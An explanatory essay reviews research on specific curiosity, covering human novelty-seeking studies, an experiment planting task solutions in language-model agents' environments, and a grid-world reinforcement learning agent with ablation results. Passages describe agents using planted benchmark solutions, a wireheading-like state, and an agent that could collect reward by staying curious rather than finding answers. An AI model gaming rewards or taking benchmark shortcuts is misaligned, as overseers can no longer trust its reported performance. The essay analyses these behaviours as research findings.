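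The evidence that novelty drives exploration is particularly direct. In *Novelty is not surprise*, participants made sequences of choices to find a rewarding state. A model in which people seek rarely visited states explained their choices better than models based on random exploration, initial optimism or the search for surprise. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people searching for money explored too much because novel parts of the environment distracted them, even when exploring did not help.

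These results are evidence that people behave like agents with a novelty bonus, at least while searching an unfamiliar environment. They are weaker evidence about specific curiosity. Participants in *Novelty is not surprise* were sure that a rewarding state existed but didn't know how to reach it, so the way to the reward would qualify as a known unknown. But they wanted the reward as well as the answer, which makes it hard to isolate curiosity.

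Nagel argues that surprise itself works as a reward, and one of her examples is an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan. They left participants in a room with 30 trick pens. Ten were labeled with stickers as giving a painful shock when clicked, ten were labeled as safe, and ten could do either. Participants clicked the uncertain pens more than the other two kinds combined. This fits surprise as a reward, but it fits specific curiosity equally well, since participants could learn what each uncertain pen did by clicking it once. A better test would let people click the same pen again after learning what it did. If curiosity ceases when satisfied, they should lose interest in that pen immediately.

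### Present language-model agents

Many current AI agents use large language models to generate text and issue commands to a computer. Whether these agents investigate what they come across is related to, but separate from, whether they have the five properties. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) studies "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

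The researchers planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment for three sets of tasks. For Terminal-Bench, which consists of varied command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software faults, the solution was a file in the working folder. For AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars, agents could get it through an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers then counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened, ran or called it.

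| Tasks | Runs in which agents saw the solution | Runs in which agents used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b received the help text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

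Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' reasoning after each ignored solution, and it found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution in over 96% of these cases. Inattention explains fewer cases on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution and moved on in 45% of them. Prompting the model to reflect when it found a solution raised its use of solutions there from 37% to 53%, and explicitly telling it to find and run the file raised it to 95%.

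More reasoning also raised the rate for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. The prompt that led to the most use of planted solutions also gave the best results on the original tasks. But when agents were given a dedicated file-editing tool, they completed more tasks and became less likely to use a solution they had seen, so environmental curiosity and success don't always go together. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

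In Ady and colleagues' terms, the planted file might induce curiosity about its contents, or it might satisfy an existing desire to know how to do the task. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it doesn't test whether an agent stops once it has an answer or seeks out new questions.

In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted a psychological questionnaire on curiosity for language models and combined the models' answers with tests of behaviour. They concluded that the models can show humanlike patterns of curiosity, but that these patterns do not reflect an intrinsic trait. Telling models to imitate curious strategies still improved their performance on some tasks. These findings concern curiosity as a lasting trait, whereas Ady and colleagues consider it as a temporary state.

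The questions a model asks in conversation are another possible sign of curiosity. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) separates language models' curiosity-oriented questions from other things they say to users, and reports that reflective and exploratory questions can encourage people to stay curious. But a model can ask such a question without doing anything to find the answer, so the wording alone is weak evidence of directedness.

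In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore by chance. Raising a model's temperature, for example, makes its output more varied but gives it no information about its environment. Consistent with this argument, Engländer and colleagues found that changing the temperature had almost no effect on how often agents used the planted solutions.

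Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions in order to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned. An open-ended curious agent must also choose what to investigate. They accept that a language model can improve its predictions by learning from the text in its context, but argue that this doesn't by itself make the model choose informative actions, and that the improvement is lost once the text is removed.

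These requirements come from the intrinsic-reward tradition, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed some of the earliest curious machines, co-wrote the paper that lists them. Choosing actions for what they teach is close to directedness, and keeping what was learned is necessary for coherent long-term learning. But they don't require an agent to drop a question once it has the answer, or to return to places where it has found good questions before.

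## The agent built to show three of the properties

Ady and colleagues tested directedness, cessation and voluntary exposure in a small simulated world that mirrors the bookshop example. They left out transience and coherent long-term learning because long searches and shifting attention would have made the other three properties harder to study. They offer the agent as one possible way to build the properties and don't recommend it as a final design.

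### The grid

The agent's world is a grid of 11 by 11 squares. The central square represents the bookshop, and the agent becomes curious whenever it enters that square. A target then appears on one of nine squares in the second row from the top, each equally likely. The target represents the page with the answer, which differs from book to book.

At each step the agent can move up, diagonally up, left or right, or stay where it is, but it can't move down. An upward move from the top row takes it to the middle of the bottom row, which Ady and colleagues compare to a home that someone regularly returns to. They ruled out downward moves to make the agent's routes easier to see, and report similar patterns in versions with other moves. The environment gives no reward, so the agent's preferences can come only from its curiosity.

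### The algorithm

The agent has a lasting value function, $V$, which holds its long-term preferences, and a temporary one, $V_{curious}$, which guides it while it is curious. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* adapts this arrangement from Dyna-2, which David Silver and co-authors introduced in 2008 and used for playing games. In Dyna-2, the lasting function captured what held across matches, and the temporary one captured what was specific to the current match.

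When the agent enters the central square, the program picks a target and calculates the temporary values by value iteration, a standard method that uses a map of the environment. For this calculation, the target square has a reward of 0 and every other square has a reward of −1, to represent the unpleasantness of not knowing. Squares nearer the target therefore have higher temporary values. The agent shows directedness because it always moves to the best neighbouring square, which takes it straight to the target.

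When the agent arrives, the program deletes the target and resets all the temporary values to zero, which produces cessation. The agent then goes back to following $V$. It takes a random action on a fifth of its steps and otherwise moves to the neighbouring square with the highest lasting value, breaking ties at random.

Voluntary exposure comes from a change to the way the agent learns $V$. After each move from a square $x$ to a square $x'$, it calculates

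$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - \left[V(x) + V_{curious}(x)\right]$$

and adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(x)$. Without $V_{curious}$, this would be ordinary temporal-difference learning. The temporary values are negative, so subtracting them raises the lasting value of the squares the agent passes through while curious. Ady and colleagues say that this change came more from intuition than from theory. They wanted curiosity to leave the agent with a lasting preference for places that raise questions, but no such preference for the places that answer them.

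### The first cycle in numbers

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.01, the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.9, and every lasting value starts at zero. A square next to the target has a temporary value of −1. One move further away, the value is $-1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -1.9$, and the same calculation gives −2.71 and then −3.44 at the centre. When the agent leaves the centre for the first time, the next square still has a lasting value of zero, so

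$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0 - [0 + (-3.44)] = 3.44$$

and the lasting value of the centre rises to $0.01 \times 3.44$, or about 0.034. The other squares on the path gain value in the same way:

| Square | Temporary value | Lasting value after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | −3.44 | 0.034 |
| After one move | −2.71 | 0.027 |
| After two moves | −1.90 | 0.019 |
| After three moves | −1.00 | 0.010 |
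| Target | 0 | 0 |

The target gains no value, because the agent is no longer curious when it leaves the target. The agent then wanders, largely at random, until it is next to a square with some lasting value. In one trial that Ady and colleagues follow in detail, the agent returned to the centre at step 16. By then, a square diagonally below the centre had gained a value of about 0.0003 ($0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.034$).

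This small value matters because the agent prefers the highest-valued neighbour, however narrow the margin. The next time the agent comes near that square, it will probably step onto it and then into the centre. Each return can lengthen the trail by one square, so the agent needs at least five returns before the trail reaches the bottom row. Ady and colleagues expect that eligibility traces, which give credit to several recent squares at once, would speed this up, but they left the traces out to keep the results easy to interpret.

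### What each part contributes

Ady and colleagues ran 30 trials of 5,000 steps, each starting at the centre. By the end, the centre had the highest average lasting value, and values rose along the path from the bottom row up to it. The values of the possible targets stayed near zero throughout. The agent had learned to return to the centre, but not to targets it had already visited.

They then removed one part of the algorithm at a time. Ady gives the average number of generated targets that each version reached, counting only the first visit to each:

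| Version of the agent | Mean first visits to targets |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 362.9 |
| Unpleasantness replaced with a positive quality | 368.3 |
| Without voluntary exposure | 54.2 |
| Without the unpleasantness term | 22.3 |
| Without directedness | 1.2 |
| Without cessation | 1.0 |

The shortest possible cycle takes 11 moves: four to the target, two to leave the top of the grid and five to return to the centre. An agent could therefore reach at most about 455 targets in a trial, and the full agent reached roughly 80% of that number despite its random moves.

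Without voluntary exposure, the agent still went straight to each target, but it never learned to prefer the centre and found it only by chance. Without cessation, it went to the first target and stayed there, making 4,996 repeat visits. It never returned to the centre, even though it had learned to value the centre most.

Removing the unpleasantness term left every temporary value at zero, so the agent moved at random. The agent without directedness did far worse than this random baseline. It followed its lasting values even while curious, got stuck on whatever route had first gained value, and reached no target in nearly half of the trials.

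In the version with a positive quality, the target had a reward of 1, all other squares had a reward of 0, and the program added the temporary values instead of subtracting them. With the same random seed, this agent behaved identically to the original for the first 1,071 steps. Ady and colleagues conclude that their agent doesn't need a negative value function to show cycles of curiosity.

This result gives little evidence about whether human curiosity is unpleasant. Subtracting a negative number and adding a positive one both raise the lasting value, so curiosity makes a place more attractive in both versions. If the program had added the negative values, the agent would have learned to avoid the bookshop. The original agent seeks out curiosity because the researchers chose to reverse the sign of the unpleasantness, and the experiment doesn't explain why a person would seek out an unpleasant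 state.

### Larger grids and the agent that got stuck

Ady and colleagues also tried grids of 11 rows by 101 columns and 101 rows by 11 columns, again running 30 trials of 5,000 steps for each setting. The centre of curiosity had the highest lasting value at the end of every trial, so the basic preference still developed, but the agent could not always act on it.

In the wide grid, the target could be almost 50 columns away, so the agent often passed through other possible target squares. These squares gained lasting value even though the agent had not found an answer there on those visits. Ady and colleagues are unsure whether this is a fault, since it could be useful to value the processes that have led to answers before.

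The problem became serious when they removed the return to the bottom centre. An agent that left the top of the grid now reappeared at the bottom, in the column it was moving into. In one trial, the agent visited the curiosity-inducing square only twice. After travelling left to its second target, it spent most of the trial revisiting an area it had crossed on the way.

In principle, the agent should unlearn this preference, because lasting values shrink when it visits squares without being curious, but they shrink very slowly. An agent that stays on one square reduces that square's value by $\alpha(1-\gamma)$, or 0.1%, per step, so halving the value would take about 690 steps. Ady and colleagues suspect that the problem would often not arise for animals and people, who regularly return home and can learn the way from there.

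In the tall grid, distance from home strongly affected how fast the agent learned. The researchers placed the curiosity-inducing square either five rows above the bottom or halfway up. The shortest cycle takes 101 moves in both cases, but the agent learned the way much faster when the square was near the bottom. When the square was halfway up, the agent often missed it and wandered above it. A trial allows about 50 trips up the grid, and each trip lengthens the trail by at most one square, so the agent barely had time to learn a 50-move route.

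### What the researchers supplied by hand

A hand-coded module makes the agent curious at one fixed location and gives it the target's location, so the agent does not work out for itself what to be curious about or where to find the answer. The researchers also gave it a perfect map, which they acknowledge is rarely possible in real settings.

*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* uses two pictures of a mug to illustrate what the agent lacks. Some of the writing on the mug is out of sight in the first picture, and the caption includes an instruction to turn to the next page to rotate the mug. A curious reader notices that something is hidden, imagines what they would have to observe, and thinks of an action that would reveal it, such as turning the mug or walking around it. A complete agent would have to do all of this.

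These omissions affect directedness most. That property concerns the search for something unknown, but this agent already has its target's exact location and a route to it. The target also contains no information, so the number of targets reached measures completed cycles rather than learning. The experiment shows that the three mechanisms work together when the question and route are supplied, but not that a machine can form a known unknown and use it to guide a search, which is the harder part of the proposal.

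The agent receives no external reward, and Ady and colleagues leave the balance between such rewards and curiosity to future work. With these settings, the first step from the centre counts for as much as an external reward of 3.44, and a very distant target would raise this to almost 10. Curiosity could therefore easily outweigh rewards of about 1 for useful work.

### An intrinsic reward for being curious

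Ady writes that the agent does not use the standard framework of intrinsic reward. The following analysis, which is not hers, suggests that the difference is smaller than this implies. Moving one term in the update gives

$$\delta = \left[R - V_{curious}(x)\right] + \gamma V(x') - V(x)$$

This is ordinary temporal-difference learning with an added reward of $-V_{curious}(x)$, which is positive while the agent is curious and zero otherwise. The agent's own algorithm generates this reward, so the lasting values do come from an intrinsic reward. The agent receives it for being curious, whereas the usual bonuses reward it for reaching something new.

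The design still differs from the usual one because the agent ignores its lasting values while it is curious. If it chose its actions to maximise the added reward, it would have a reason never to find the answer. By waiting on the central square and staying curious, it could earn 3.44 at every step, for a discounted total of about 34. Going straight to each target and back to the centre would earn it only about 12. Directedness prevents this by having the temporary values determine the agent's actions until it reaches the target.

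The agent without directedness lacked this protection. It circled through part of the grid while still in its curious state, and the squares on its route kept gaining value with nothing to stop them. Ady and colleagues say that this state no longer reflects curiosity and is closer to wireheading, in which an agent obtains its reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The comparison is loose, since wireheading often refers to an agent that tampers with the signal itself, whereas this agent only collected a reward that the update already provided.

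The rearranged update also explains why the agent got stuck in the wide grid. $V$ records the value of each square but not whether the agent was curious while visiting it. Squares on the way to an old target keep the value they gained from curiosity, so they still attract the agent when it is no longer curious and can get no reward there. Keeping separate lasting values for curious and non-curious visits would probably remove much of the problem.

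The agent therefore also values a question more when its answer is farther away. A complete trip to a target one move away earns a discounted total of 1, while a trip to a target four moves away earns about 8.1. An agent with a choice of bookshops would learn to prefer the one whose questions took longest to answer, even if the answers were worthless.

Ady and colleagues did not compare their agent with any that used a conventional intrinsic reward. They considered the comparison inappropriate because the two benefits of such rewards, repeated visits and staying at the edge of explored territory, do not help in this grid. They tried a version without cessation in which the motivation faded over time, but left out the results, which they called "rather uninteresting".

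This is a good reason not to use the grid to judge which method explores better. But Ady and colleagues also hold that learners with intrinsic reward would not show the whole bookshop pattern, and the grid would be a good place to test that claim. One learner to test is an agent that knows its current target and is rewarded only the first time it gets there. It might well learn to go to the target, leave, and return to the centre for another.

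### Earlier work on specific curiosity in machines

Ady and colleagues claim too much when they write in their conclusion that they have "for the first time translated the idea of specific curiosity" to machine intelligence. Grace and Maher's 2015 paper *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* had already set out a formal framework for specific curiosity in creative systems, and Ady and colleagues cite its definition.

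The framework starts from surprise. A system learns rules about what is likely in some field, such as cooking, and how confident it should be in each prediction. If it meets something it had confidently predicted was unlikely, it identifies the rules that made the wrong prediction and temporarily searches for more things that break them. Grace and Maher imagine a recipe system that encounters chicken paprikash, which they describe as a roux-based sauce with curry-like spices. The surprised system might then try a roux with chocolate or bake a curry into a pie. A system that had seen too few recipes to be confident would learn from the new one without becoming curious.

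The recipe system was hypothetical in 2015, but Grace and Maher reported in *Surprise-Triggered Reformulation of Design Goals* (2016) that they had implemented a model of surprise and changing goals for cooking. Ady and colleagues can therefore make only the narrower claim that they built specific curiosity with these three properties into a reinforcement learning agent.

Grace and Maher explain how curiosity could arise from what a system has learned, whereas the grid-world agent relies on a hand-coded module for this. But their system looks for more surprises of the same kind, so no single answer would satisfy its curiosity. A surprise-based trigger might fill one of the gaps in the grid-world agent, but the agent would still need a way to turn the surprise into a question and work out where to look.

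### Who decides what curiosity should be

In a short ethical commentary in her thesis, Ady worries about how researchers justify work like this. They are expected to emphasise how useful curiosity is, and she repeats the curiosity scholar Shankar's warning that valuing curiosity only for its benefits can limit people's ability to explore their own curiosities.

Ady also asks whether AI researchers have an obligation to build curiosity as it is or as it ought to be. A "safe" curiosity might leave out whatever makes curiosity dangerous, but someone would have to decide what that is. Building curious machines could even change what people mean by "curiosity". Ady does not answer these questions. Her own agent already involves such a choice, since the sign of one term in its update determines whether it learns to seek out curiosity or to avoid it.
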